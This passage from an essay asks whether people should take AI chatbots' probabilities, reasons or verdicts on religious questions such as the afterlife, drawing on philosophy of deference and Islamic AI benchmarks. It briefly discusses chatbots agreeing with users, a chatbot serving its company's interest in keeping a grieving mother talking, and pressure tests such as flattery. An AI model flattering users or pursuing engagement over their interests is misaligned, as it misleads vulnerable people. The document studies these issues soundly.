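A chatbot asked about the afterlife might give a probability instead of a "yes". A user could treat the chatbot as an expert function, which means adopting its probabilities as Elga adopts his weather forecaster's. *Deference Done Right* lists other candidates for expert functions, including objective chances, highly rational agents and one's own future opinions.

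Adopting an AI's probability as your own sensibly requires evidence that the AI is calibrated, which nobody can collect for questions about the afterlife. It also requires the AI to have a single probability to adopt. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Deference Done Better* that their model assigns the expert a unique, precise probability function in each possible situation. But a chatbot may answer 30 percent to one wording of a question and 45 percent to another, and it isn't obvious which of these is its opinion.

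Dorst and his co-authors focus mainly on a different difficulty, that many experts doubt themselves. Suppose an adviser is only 70 percent sure that its own probabilities are the ones to follow. If you assume that they are, then under that assumption you should be certain of it. But adopting all of the adviser's probabilities under the same assumption would leave you only 70 percent sure of it, which is a contradiction. The rule for expert functions therefore can't apply to all the probabilities of an adviser with such doubts, and an AI that admits it may be a poor guide on religion could well have them.

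Some philosophers have tried to repair the rule by telling you to adopt the opinions the adviser would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities, and the adviser always gives an 80 percent probability to the false one. If it learned that its probabilities were the expert's, it would know which possibility was true, so its corrected opinions would be perfect. You could therefore satisfy the repaired rule while knowing that the adviser's actual opinions always favor the false possibility.

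### Letting the source's probabilities decide

They propose that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision you might face, that it be made using that person's probabilities instead of yours. They compare this to giving the person power of attorney. The goals remain yours, and the person supplies only the probabilities.

Suppose you are 50–50 between two possibilities, A and B. An expert will be 90 percent sure of A if A is true, and 80 percent sure of B if B is true. The expert is never certain, but is always closer to the truth than you are. If you were offered an even bet on A or B, you would expect to break even by choosing for yourself, whereas the expert would pick the winner every time, so you should let the expert choose.

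Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t:

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

If X is whether it will rain, this means that if you learn the expert is at least 75 percent confident of rain, you become at least 75 percent confident too. The condition is provably equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, except where you are sure the two will match.

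People usually trust an expert on one subject only, and for this kind of trust the account fits well with weighing the expert's answer as evidence. An online follow-up to the paper, *local trust*, describes a rain forecaster called Alice. You start out thinking the chance of rain is 40 percent. When Alice says 75 percent, you move to 70, because she is a little overconfident at that level. You trust her enough that you would rather base your bets on her probabilities than on your original 40 percent, but you do best by correcting her forecast with what you know about her.

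The mother in Chennai can use this account to find out how much she trusts a chatbot. Suppose she is considering an expensive rite that would help her daughter only if the dead live on. She can ask herself whether she would rather base the decision on ChatGPT's probability of an afterlife or on her own. If she would hate to rely on ChatGPT's, she trusts it less on this subject than she may have thought.

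Her answer wouldn't show that her trust was reasonable. According to a comment under *local trust*, the condition depends on how you react to Alice's numbers, and whether Alice is calibrated doesn't settle whether you can meet it. A person could meet the condition for the afterlife simply by being convinced that chatbots have special insight into it. She can use the mathematics to work out what that conviction commits her to, but she would still need a reason to expect the chatbot to be more accurate than she is. She could keep a record of the rain and change her mind about Alice, but she would probably never find out in this life whether the rite had helped.

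Delegation in practice also raises the problem of whose goals the AI serves. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to AI systems whose aims may differ from their users'. It concludes that handing over every decision is rational only if the AI's values match the user's almost perfectly and the user totally trusts its beliefs, conditions it argues people can rarely meet. Handing over one kind of decision is easier to justify. People let financial advisers invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' greater competence makes up for the difference in aims. A chatbot that decided about the rite might likewise serve its company's interest in keeping the mother talking. But nobody knows whether it is better than she is at judging if the dead live on, so there is no known gain in accuracy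 to make up for that conflict of interest.

### Are the numbers just made up?

The 80 and 78 percent in the example are invented, as is the woman's starting belief of 50 percent. Nobody has measured how often a chatbot would say "yes" if the dead lived on, or how often it would if they didn't. Zagzebski's point that believers don't put percentages on religions also applies here. A result of 50.6 percent looks like a measurement, and a reader might reasonably object that it gives a guess too much authority.

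The objection is correct that the numbers can't be precise, but some conclusions don't depend on them. Three copies of a source count as one whatever the likelihood ratio is, and an answer that a chatbot would give regardless of the truth provides no evidence.

Even people who avoid numbers make the judgments that numbers would express. Suppose a man is undecided about whether there is an afterlife, talks to a chatbot for an evening, and ends up nearly certain there is one, solely because the chatbot said so. If "undecided" means about 50 percent and "nearly certain" about 90, he has treated the chatbot as nine times as likely to say this if there is an afterlife as if there isn't. He may never have thought about it in those terms, but once he does, he will have trouble defending it.

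Someone unsure of the ratio should put a range into the formula. If she thinks it could be anything from 0.9 to 1.5, and she starts at 50 percent, she should end up somewhere between 47 and 60 percent. Because the range includes 1, she can't tell whether the chatbot's "yes" should make her more or less confident. This part of the objection still holds, and it matters more than the exact figure. On the total evidence view, a chatbot's verdict on the afterlife can carry some weight, but for most people that weight will be too small and uncertain to distinguish from none. They should leave their belief roughly where it was, unless the reply also contains a fact or argument they hadn't considered, which they can weigh on its own merits.

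## The case for taking an AI's reasons but not its verdicts

Someone could consider an AI's arguments but ignore its conclusions as a rule. This is ordinary caution when the AI's reliability is unknown. Pessimists about moral deference have a broader reason for the rule. They think something is wrong with believing a moral claim on another person's word, even when you know that person is reliable. If they are right, and the same holds for religion, it would be wrong to defer to even a much better AI about God.

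### Why meat is different from the weather

*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) argues that a friend's word is enough for believing that it is raining, but that if she tells you a war is unjust, you would do well to think it through yourself. The standard example of relying on someone else's moral judgement comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She knows the friend is usually reliable, so she believes it. Many philosophers find this troubling, though they would not object to her relying on a friend for cooking advice.

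In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers any moral question. He thinks there would be something wrong with simply deferring to it, even if everyone knew it was reliable. For Howell, whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains their belief, so a person whose friend's remark leads her to see for herself what is wrong with eating animals hasn't deferred. He also thinks some kinds of moral deference are worse than others. Asking an expert which animals feel pain is harmless, because the expert supplies only facts. Asking a priest whether honesty or respect for your parents should win in a particular case is a little troubling, although the values are still yours. Adopting a new basic value because someone tells you to is the worst, and a chatbot user could easily do all three in one evening.

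Few pessimists think moral deference is always wrong. Fileva describes a presumption against it, meaning that you need a special reason to let someone else settle a moral question for you, but not to let a friend work out the tip. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, adds that forming a moral belief on someone's word is less of a problem than continuing to hold it on that basis. If a friend tells you about the habits of arctic foxes, you can still rely on her word 20 years later. But it is disappointing if, after 20 years, her word is still your only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction.

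### Understanding, character and authenticity

Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may gain knowledge from her friend but not an understanding of why eating meat is wrong. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reason from it to the conclusion and back, including in similar cases. Without that understanding, Eleanor may have no idea what to think about leather or eggs. Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of what people do. If Eleanor gives up meat because her friend told her to, she may be doing the right thing, but she isn't responding to whatever makes it right, such as the suffering of animals. A chatbot gives its users, at best, access to a moral compass, while Hills's view, quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, is that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass."

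Pessimists about moral testimony think we shouldn't adopt a moral view just because someone tells us it is true. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Hopkins asked whether this is because testimony fails to make moral knowledge available, or because some norm forbids us to use the knowledge it provides. He thought pessimists should choose the second explanation, and that the norm would require us to grasp the reasons for a moral view ourselves. He left open whether pessimism is correct. The distinction matters for AI because a more reliable system might make moral knowledge available, but it could not remove a norm against using that knowledge.

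Howell doubts that a lack of understanding is the only problem with deference. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and works out the rest. Ursula can't explain her actions or follow a sophisticated argument, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Hills's account seems to favour Urkel, while most people would rather have Ursula as a neighbour. Howell concludes that deference bypasses character. A generous person is disposed to give and feels good about giving. Someone who gives on the app's advice shows that he wants to get morality right, which is a virtue, but his belief may be unconnected to his other feelings and habits.

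The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that people dislike moral deference because it seems inauthentic. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) tested this in two experiments. In the larger one, about 900 people in the United States each read one of four stories about a character named Eleanor. They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how they felt about her and whether she was being true to herself.

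| What Eleanor did | Feelings about her | True to herself |
|---|---|---|
| Thought through whether eating meat is wrong | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Took her friend's word that it is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Looked into how to cook meat | 4.94 | 5.60 |
| Took her friend's word on how to cook it | 4.94 | 4.85 |

People thought less of Eleanor when she deferred about morality but not when she deferred about cooking. In Brick's statistical model, lower authenticity ratings accounted for about 70 percent of the effect of moral deference on people's feelings. But Brick measured how authentic Eleanor seemed without varying it, so some people may have called her inauthentic because they already disapproved of her. Even if authenticity explains the unease, it may not justify it. Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity stands up to scrutiny, and Brick leaves open whether the results favour the pessimists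 or their opponents, the optimists.

### What the optimists reply

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) points out that people take moral advice all the time. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer, for more money than hers. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust. She is better placed to answer because she has nothing to gain, and if they kept thinking about it after hearing her view, they might talk themselves into the answer that suits them. Some people are also better than others at noticing unfairness, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays.

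Sliwa thinks something other than deference explains the troubling cases. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, the problem is that he needs to ask. Eleanor's problem is that her question is controversial, so another friend, just as reliable in general, might have told her the opposite. Likewise, the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one of the experts who disagree.

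Sliwa defends moral deference, but this argument counts against deferring to a chatbot about God, because thoughtful people disagree about God at least as much as they do about meat. Her defence works better for everyday questions in religious life, such as whether it is fair to leave all the arrangements for a parent's funeral to one sister. An AI with good judgment about fairness could be as useful there as Tom and Sara's friend.

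David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) bases its case for deferring to others' moral judgment on the duty to reduce the risk of doing wrong. When his country, Israel, goes to war, Enoch tends to get swept up in the general enthusiasm and regret it weeks later. His colleague Alon usually holds from the start the view Enoch eventually reaches. If Enoch has to vote during a new conflict, he thinks he should adopt Alon's view, because relying on his own would be reckless. Knutzen agrees when a decision is urgent and a great deal is at stake, but he thinks the argument proves too much if it covers every small risk, since parents don't have to hand over their children to whoever would raise them best.

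Some religious decisions are urgent in this way. Parents whose faith makes them hesitate over a blood transfusion for their child could do something terrible by insisting on their own judgment. But most people who ask about the afterlife aren't about to wrong anyone. They also lack Enoch's evidence for trusting his adviser, Alon, which is that he repeatedly ends up agreeing with Alon once he has calmed down. If a woman ends up agreeing with a chatbot about God after months of talking to it, the conversations may simply have persuaded her.

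Optimists can also argue that testimony passes on the speaker's justification, or "warrant", whatever the subject. If your friend knows that the tram leaves at nine, or that a joke is cruel, you can come to know it by believing her. Howell, a pessimist, accepts much of this. If people can know moral truths, he finds it hard to see why they couldn't learn them from one another. But a speaker can't pass on warrant she doesn't have. An AI could pass on knowledge of the afterlife only if it had some, and that is as hard to establish as moral expertise, which the philosopher Sarah McGrath doubts anyone can identify.

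In *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a simpler point against Hills. He agrees that understanding is better than mere knowledge, but argues that this doesn't show anyone would do better to disregard a reliable source. Eleanor could believe her friend today and work out the reasons next week. This seems right, and it fits Knutzen's view that the main problem is continuing to defer.

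Pessimists don't have to ignore other people's verdicts either. In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz distinguishes three responses to disagreement: becoming less confident, suspending judgment and switching to the other person's view. Only switching means holding a belief on someone else's word. A man who is certain that death is the end could become less sure after learning that a capable AI disagrees, and no plausible pessimist would have to object. He would still need some reason to think the AI is reliable on the subject.

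### Does understanding matter in the same way for God?

Knutzen suspects that the puzzle extends well beyond ethics. He hypothesizes that, other things being equal, people shouldn't defer about whether there is a God, what the meaning of life is or whom to marry, even if deferring would make their beliefs more accurate, because making up their own minds about such things has special importance. He says that someone would have to find the values that support this in each case.

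Some of the values that support taking an AI's reasons but not its verdicts in ethics also apply in religion. Suppose a woman believes that God is merciful only because a chatbot told her so. She may have trouble working out what this means for her when someone who has hurt her wants forgiveness. Howell's point about character applies too, since many religions call for trust, gratitude and hope as well as belief, and she could believe what the chatbot told her without gaining any of them.

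Whether God exists or the dead live on is a different kind of question from a moral one. The mother in Chennai wants to know whether her daughter still exists in some form. If a source she knew to be right about this told her only "yes", that answer would be very valuable to her, and it would be strange to tell her to disregard it until she had worked through the philosophy of mind. Her question is more like asking whether a missing relative is alive than whether eating meat is wrong. Pessimism therefore gives her little reason to reject an AI's verdict on it. She has a simpler reason to reject the verdict, which is that nobody knows whether the AI is right.

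The problem with deferring to others about God is also probably not a lack of understanding. Fileva notes that people rely on moral intuitions they can't explain, and that hardly anyone thinks this improper. Similarly, a man who believes in God because he sometimes senses a presence when he prays may be unable to explain why there is a God, but he hasn't borrowed his belief from anyone. Fileva's own explanation of the problem with deferring in ethics is that people owe it to their community to do their share of the moral reasoning. It is less clear that they owe anyone their own reasoning about whether God exists.

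Knutzen adds that most adults can contribute to moral reasoning because it uses concepts from ordinary life, whereas few can contribute to physics. Some religious questions need only ordinary experience, while others need specialist knowledge. Anyone who has loved a child can think about whether a good God would let a child die. But the argument that the constants of physics show signs of design relies on some physics, which most people have to take on trust.

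### Choosing what your life should be

The case for making up your own mind is stronger when the question is what to do with your life. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices whose results you can't imagine beforehand, such as having a first child. You can't make these choices in the usual way, by picturing each life and comparing them. Paul likens them to an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but becoming vampires also changed what they want.

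Joining a religious order may be a choice of this kind. A chatbot could summarise what hundreds of nuns have written about convent life, but a woman considering it would still not know what it would be like for her. She also could not learn from the summary whether to go by what she wants now or what she would want after ten years in the convent. Paul suggests that people in this position ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

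Other people's experience is still relevant. Patients can learn that most people are glad they had an operation without having to imagine it, and a woman deciding whether to enter a convent would learn something useful if she found out that half the novices leave within a year. Paul objects to letting such evidence replace the woman's own point of view. That objection is strong where the answer depends partly on what she is prepared to commit herself to. An AI that told her to enter the convent might know a lot about convents, but it couldn't make the commitment for her.

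### Machines that inspire instead of commanding

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies the moral deference debate to artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to help people become morally better. It distinguishes learning by deference from learning by inspiration. Sonja learns by deference if she believes it is raining because Rahij tells her so, and by inspiration if he points to the window and she sees the rain for herself. An "authority machine" gives moral advice for users to follow, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about.

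Landes and colleagues worry that authority machines, whose moral advice users take on trust, would cause people to lose moral skills, much as drivers who rely on GPS get worse at finding their way. They compare taking moral advice this way to "skipping leg day at the gym". If such a machine stopped working, its users would be no better at moral decisions than before they had it. Landes and colleagues prefer a Socratic design proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in which the AI asks people for their reasons and points out contradictions, vague words and missing facts. But asking questions isn't enough, because a question such as "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can be a disguised instruction. Even a flat assertion can be a source of inspiration if the user decides for herself whether to accept it.

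This kind of learning doesn't require a reliable source. Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij in which one tells the other, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats". One day Rahij's joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. He would have said the same thing if her statistics had been perfect, so his remark wasn't evidence of a mistake, but it was useful because it made her look. Similarly, a chatbot might ask the mother in Chennai whether a person reborn with no memory of her family would still be her daughter. That is a good question even if the chatbot knows nothing about rebirth and has no beliefs.

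But Sonja could confirm the mistake by checking her data, and no such check exists for rebirth. The mother can check whether an argument is coherent and whether she accepts its starting points. Many arguments also rely on factual claims that she would have to look up or take on trust. If a chatbot argues for an afterlife from the experiences of patients whose hearts had stopped, she can judge the reasoning by thinking it through, but she can't judge the accuracy of the patients' testimony that way.

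Landes and colleagues accept that an inspiration machine needs some credibility with its users. Sonja usually laughs off Rahij's joke, but if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests, she would check. People don't have time to think hard about every argument, so they need some idea of which sources are worth the effort. Being worth the effort is a much lower standard than being right about God, and users can check whether a source meets it. The mother can tell whether a chatbot's earlier questions made her notice something she had missed.

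### Deferring without noticing

People who think they are judging an AI's reasons may instead be deferring to it. Fritz imagines a churchgoer who immediately finds every moral claim her pastor makes obvious. She believes the claims because they seem true to her, yet this is as troubling as open deference. A fluent chatbot could have the same effect on someone who knows little theology. If they can't tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good, considering only the chatbot's reasons won't protect them.

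The choice of reasons can also mislead a reader even when each reason is good. Knutzen borrows the philosopher Eric Wiland's distinction between deferring about which reasons bear on a question and deferring about how much they weigh. Suppose there are five good arguments for an afterlife and five equally good ones against, and a chatbot presents four for and one against. A reader could weigh all five correctly and still end up believing in an afterlife because of what the chatbot left out. In one respect this is worse than a bare verdict, which she would at least have recognised as the chatbot's opinion.

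Hills's list of abilities provides a partial test. A week later, the reader can try to explain the argument in her own words, or apply it to a case the chatbot didn't mention. If she can't, she is probably relying on the chatbot's word. Fileva observes that once you understand the reasons for a moral belief, you needn't give it up just because the person who first convinced you changes their mind. For a similar test, the reader could open a new conversation and ask for the best case on the other side. If she finds whichever case she read last completely convincing, the writing is probably persuading her more than the reasons are.

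These tests expose weak understanding better than they reveal omissions, because the opposing case also comes from a chatbot. To find what both conversations left out, the reader would need other sources, such as a book by someone who disagrees or a friend from another tradition. Experiments that compare good reasons with bad ones and with none can test how well people judge an AI's reasons in practice. A reader who fails the tests can still learn from the arguments, but she should be as cautious about a conclusion she reached with the chatbot's help as about its verdict.

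## The case for leaving authority with religious traditions

According to the fourth position, authority on faith belongs to a community and the teachers it trains, appoints and can correct, so a Muslim unsure about a fast should ask a scholar and use a chatbot at most to find the relevant text. Zagzebski also treats a religious community as an authority, but under her tests, a source need only serve the believer better than the believer's own thinking would, so an AI could pass. Defenders of tradition often think that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to hold this authority, however well it answers.

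### What religious authorities think a machine lacks

The most detailed official statement is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence grows in a body and over a lifetime, and that no device working only with data can match what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. It also argues that only a human being can be a moral agent, who listens to conscience, chooses freely and accepts the consequences.

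The Vatican welcomes many uses of AI, including those that bring people together, but it warns that people who have drifted from religion may turn to AI for meaning. It calls putting something people have made in God's place idolatry, and it thinks AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but don't speak.

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), warned in January against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle" of all advice. He was writing about advice in general and worried that people would stop thinking for themselves, which is closer to the pessimists' complaint than to a defence of the Church's authority. In May he posted that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, do not mature through relationships and bear no responsibility for consequences (TheWrap, 2026). By September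 he was saying that AI can't tell people what life means, and that this meaning grows out of their experience (EWTN News, *Pope Leo XIV warns of ’corruption of culture’*, 2026). He had already refused to authorise an AI pope that would give visitors a personal audience and answer their questions (The Good Newsroom, *Pope Nixes 'Virtual Pope' Idea, Explains Concerns About AI*).

The argument from lived experience is strong for some questions. A priest who has buried his own parents knows grief firsthand, whereas a chatbot has only text about it. But his experience doesn't tell him whether the dead live on. For that he relies on what the Church believes God has revealed, which a chatbot can also read. The Catholic case on this question therefore has to rest on the authority of the bishops' office. Catholics believe that their bishops succeed the apostles and that the Holy Spirit guides the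 Church's teaching. In his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) describes the Church's social teaching as a living tradition and asks for the Spirit's help in adding to it. If Catholics are right, a chatbot can repeat the teaching but has no authority to develop it.

The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda makes a different objection. He told Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI*, that AI may help with information, training and insight but can't "transmit spirituality". In many Hindu lineages a guru passes on a practice to a disciple in person, and his standing depends on having realised what he teaches, which a machine has not done. But it is hard for a disciple to tell whether a guru has done so, and the family in Chennai objected to theirs because he was cruel to a grieving mother.

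Islam has no pope, and Sunni scholars traditionally earn their standing by studying under other scholars. In 2019 Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched an AI service, Virtual Ifta, to answer questions about prayer. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), who developed the Sunni chatbot Ansari, are more cautious. In *Ansari*, they present it as an aid to understanding that can't replace a qualified scholar or a community. They think faith communities have spent centuries correcting the way they form people's morals, and that a language model trained outside any such community lacks the benefit of that correction.

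A few weeks after ChatGPT was released, Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in New York State, read his congregation a sermon it had written and argued that it couldn't show empathy. A story in the Talmud suggests a deeper reason for excluding machines. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about whether a certain oven can become ritually impure, and a voice from heaven takes his side. The others overrule him anyway, because the Torah "is not in heaven" and the majority decides. On a common reading, God left the interpretation of the law to the sages, so even a source known to be right has no vote, and neither would an AI more learned than every rabbi. Unlike a lack of empathy, this wouldn't change as machines improved. But this argument applies only where the community's decision helps to make an answer correct, as a court's ruling does. It doesn't apply to questions a majority can't decide,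 such as whether there is life after death.

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, an android that represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, and preaches on the Heart Sutra. Tensho Goto, a priest there, said that Buddhism is about following the Buddha's path rather than believing in a god, so it doesn't matter if a machine represents the teaching. He hoped that AI would later make Mindar wiser. But people wrote Mindar's sermon, so Goto was mainly welcoming a new way to present human teaching.

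Accountability is the most practical of these differences. A bishop can remove a priest and a congregation can dismiss a rabbi, while a chatbot user can only complain to the company or leave. However, religious bodies have often protected abusive teachers, and a guru with no institution above him may answer only to followers who can leave. Even when accountability works, it can correct only the errors a community recognises. A bishop can tell whether a sermon departs from Catholic doctrine, but that does not establish whether the doctrine is true.

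### What a tradition can check

A religious tradition has its own standards for judging an answer. In Islam the main ones are the Qur'an, the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and the schools of law. Each hadith comes with a chain of transmission, which lists who heard it from whom. Scholars grade the hadith by whether the chain is unbroken and the people in it were trustworthy. According to Kadous and colleagues, ChatGPT was telling users in mid-2025 that washing the knees is a preferred step in the ablutions before prayer. No verse, hadith or school of law mentions this, so a Muslim with the right books could show that ChatGPT was wrong.

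Some religious answers are harder to check than others. Anyone can look up a verse, but grading a hadith's reliability takes training. A ruling can be correct in one school and incorrect in another, and deciding whether it fits a person's situation takes judgment.

Akbar, Hussain and colleagues tested AI on several of these tasks in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (July 2026). They wrote 50 open-ended questions in ten sets of five, and people in Australia and the United Kingdom put them to whichever AI systems they chose. The researchers based their conclusions on the five sets with complete responses, comparing six systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Out of 5, the answers scored about 4.4 for interpreting the Qur'an, just over 4 for ethical guidance, 3.8 for pastoral advice and 3.0 for explaining hadith. They scored only 2.3 for handling differences between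 schools of law and 2.1 for legal reasoning.

The systems rarely invented sources. More often they attributed a saying to a famous hadith collection without giving its number, cited "scholars" without naming any, or blended the views of different schools. These faults matter because they stop a reader from using the tradition's own checks. ChatGPT scored 4.7 for fluency but 3.0 for the completeness of its citations. Akbar and colleagues had the same question about faith put to an AI on two phones. The answers were similar, but one cited recognised Islamic sources, while the other's sources included social media and forums.

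Akbar and colleagues don't say how many people rated the answers or how much the raters agreed. The comparison between systems is also rough because participants chose their own tools. The broader pattern is more believable, since the scores were lowest on the questions that divide Muslim scholars.

Ansari's developers tried to use citations to fix the problem. Before answering, Ansari can search the Qur'an, hadith collections, commentaries on the Qur'an and a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law. Under its instructions, it may cite hadith only from the search results and may not declare one legitimate position definitively correct. Between June 2023 and March 2026, it handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages. In a sample of 10,000, questions about what to do, such as how anaesthesia affects a fast, were about as common as questions about what Islam teaches.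 A smaller group of users came in grief or crisis.

Ansari correctly answered 94.2 percent of 10,013 multiple-choice questions about Islam, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 93.8. When the creators of a test on Islamic law put its 718 questions to Ansari, 64.5 percent of the answers were correct, against 67.7 percent for GPT-5. Ansari's hallucination rate was 21.4 percent, against 21.3 for GPT-5. The Ansari team found no hallucinations in its own check of 34 answers during Ramadan, and Kadous and colleagues call this the most important number for their central claim. The larger, independent law test deserves more weight, and it suggests that a model with access to authentic texts can still reason wrongly about them. Ansari was better at challenging false premises in questions, doing so 96.1 percent of the time, against 82.4 for GPT-5.

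### Whether an AI is good company

An assistant can know the texts and still give bad advice. In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) tried to measure how an AI's advice affects a Muslim who receives it. They took the idea from a hadith that compares a good companion to a perfume seller, whose scent rubs off on you, and a bad one to a man working a bellows, who may burn your clothes. Kadous is also the first author of the Ansari paper.

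They wrote 140 everyday dilemmas based on *Riyad al-Salihin*, a 13th-century collection of verses and hadith arranged by virtue. In each test the user describes the situation, gets an answer and then pushes back, for example by flattering the AI, insisting, or misquoting a religious ruling. Eight systems faced every dilemma with six kinds of pressure and three levels of information about the user, 20,160 conversations in all. Two AI judges placed each reply in one of five bands, from −1 for harmful company to +1 for counsel "in the Prophet's manner". These are the average scores of five of the systems after the user pushed back:

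| System | User's faith not stated | AI told the user is a practising Muslim | AI also given a one-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | +0.12 |

Ansari runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its instructions and searches added 0.74 points when the user's faith wasn't stated. When given the guide, plain Gemini scored slightly higher than Ansari. Adding one instruction, to be gentle with upset users without retracting sound advice, raised Ansari's score from +0.48 to +0.84. A page of human-written text therefore accounts for much of an AI's quality as a religious companion. This partly supports the defenders of tradition, because someone has to decide what the page says and a community can hold that person to account,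 which is why Ansari's developers publish its instructions.

The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places imply. The judges chose the same band 66 percent of the time, and no panel of Muslim scholars has yet reviewed the dilemmas or the verdicts. In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each one affectionate things the other never said. Ansari found a genuine teaching that permits telling a kind untruth to make peace, praised the plan and wrote the messages. Its response got the lowest score, and Kadous and Olsen say it misapplied the text. But the user was trying to make peace, which is the purpose the teaching allows, so a scholar might well side with Ansari.

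Another user found her mother dead eleven days ago, and her aunts want a large gathering on the fortieth day. Ansari gently declined to help organise a gathering for wailing, which the hadith forbid, and got the top score. Gemma, a Google model, helped plan it and got the lowest. A mourner with no religion might have found Gemma's reply kinder. Many Muslim families also mark the fortieth day without ritual wailing, so even within Islam the right reply may depend on what the aunts intended.

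### The tradition has no outside check either

These tests measure faithfulness to Islamic sources. If Islam is mistaken about God, a chatbot with a perfect score could be mistaken too, as could the most learned scholar. The main objection to leaving authority with traditions is that nobody has a record of how often priests, muftis or gurus are right about the afterlife. If the lack of such a record is a reason not to defer to ChatGPT, it seems to be a reason not to defer to them either. Traditions also contradict one another about rebirth, so some of them must be wrong despite their ancient texts and careful teachers.

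The philosopher William Alston answered a similar objection in *Perceiving God* (1991). You could cite astronomers' accurate eclipse predictions as evidence that your senses are reliable, but you know the predictions are accurate only because somebody looked. Alston examined the main attempts to avoid this circularity and concluded that none succeeds. Memory and reasoning have the same problem, as Zagzebski also argues. Because people can't do without such basic ways of forming beliefs, Alston thought it rational to keep using one that is socially established unless there is good reason to think it unreliable, such as constant contradictions among its results or a serious conflict with a better established practice.

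Alston argued that Christians have a practice of this kind. They form beliefs about God from experiences in which God seems present to them, for example as comforting or forgiving. They can reject a claim if it conflicts with scripture or doctrine, or if the person making it doesn't become more loving and humble. Demanding proof from outside the practice holds it to a standard that eyesight can't meet either.

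People all over the world largely agree about what they see, but religious experience leads them to incompatible beliefs. Alston admitted that this disagreement weakens a Christian's justification for her beliefs. He still thought that, without a neutral way to choose between religions, she could reasonably stay with the one that serves her well. His argument shows at most that a believer can be reasonable without an outside check. It gives her no evidence that her tradition is right. Hindus and Muslims can use the same argument, so many of the beliefs it defends must be false.

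Alston's argument also protects religious teachers only indirectly. He was defending beliefs that come from a person's own experience of God, but someone who believes in heaven because her priest says so is relying on testimony.

### Could the same argument protect trust in AI?

A chatbot user could say that her trust in AI needs no outside proof either. One reply is that Alston excuses circularity only where there is nothing more basic to appeal to, and her trust has more basic grounds. She relies on chatbots because of what she has read, what other people say and how well chatbots have answered other questions. Engineers also built them and can study how they work. But this reply also applies to trust in a particular priest, which isn't basic either.

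Age is a better way to distinguish prayer from asking a chatbot about God. Alston thought a practice that has lasted for generations deserves a presumption in its favour that a new one lacks. His example of a new practice is that of a man called Cedric, who consults sun-dried tomatoes to predict the stock market. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so asking a chatbot about God is closer in age to Cedric's method than to prayer. But every religion was new once, and in two centuries asking an AI might be an established practice with its own customs.

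The lack of independent correction is a more serious problem. Chatbots can give different answers to different wordings of a question, and they tend to agree with the user, so their answers conflict in the way Alston thought should count against a practice. Christians can test a claim about God against scripture and the judgment of other believers. If chatbot users do the same, they are relying on a tradition, and if they ask a second chatbot, it may share the first one's errors. Future models may become more consistent, but that alone wouldn't provide a way to correct them. A Muslim who uses Ansari to find hadith is in a better position, because she uses it within a practice that already has ways to correct it.

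### People with no tradition or no teacher

Alston's advice to stay with an established practice is no help to someone who has none. Others have a tradition but can't reach a teacher, or are afraid to ask one. In *Should you heed AI’s spiritual advice?* (2026), Marcos Cruz, a 17-year-old Catholic who helps lead a youth group, understands why his generation asks chatbots, which never answer irritably or call a question ridiculous, and are available when you lie awake wondering whether God exists. He thinks AI sometimes helps, but fears that young people are "mistaking the doorway for the room".

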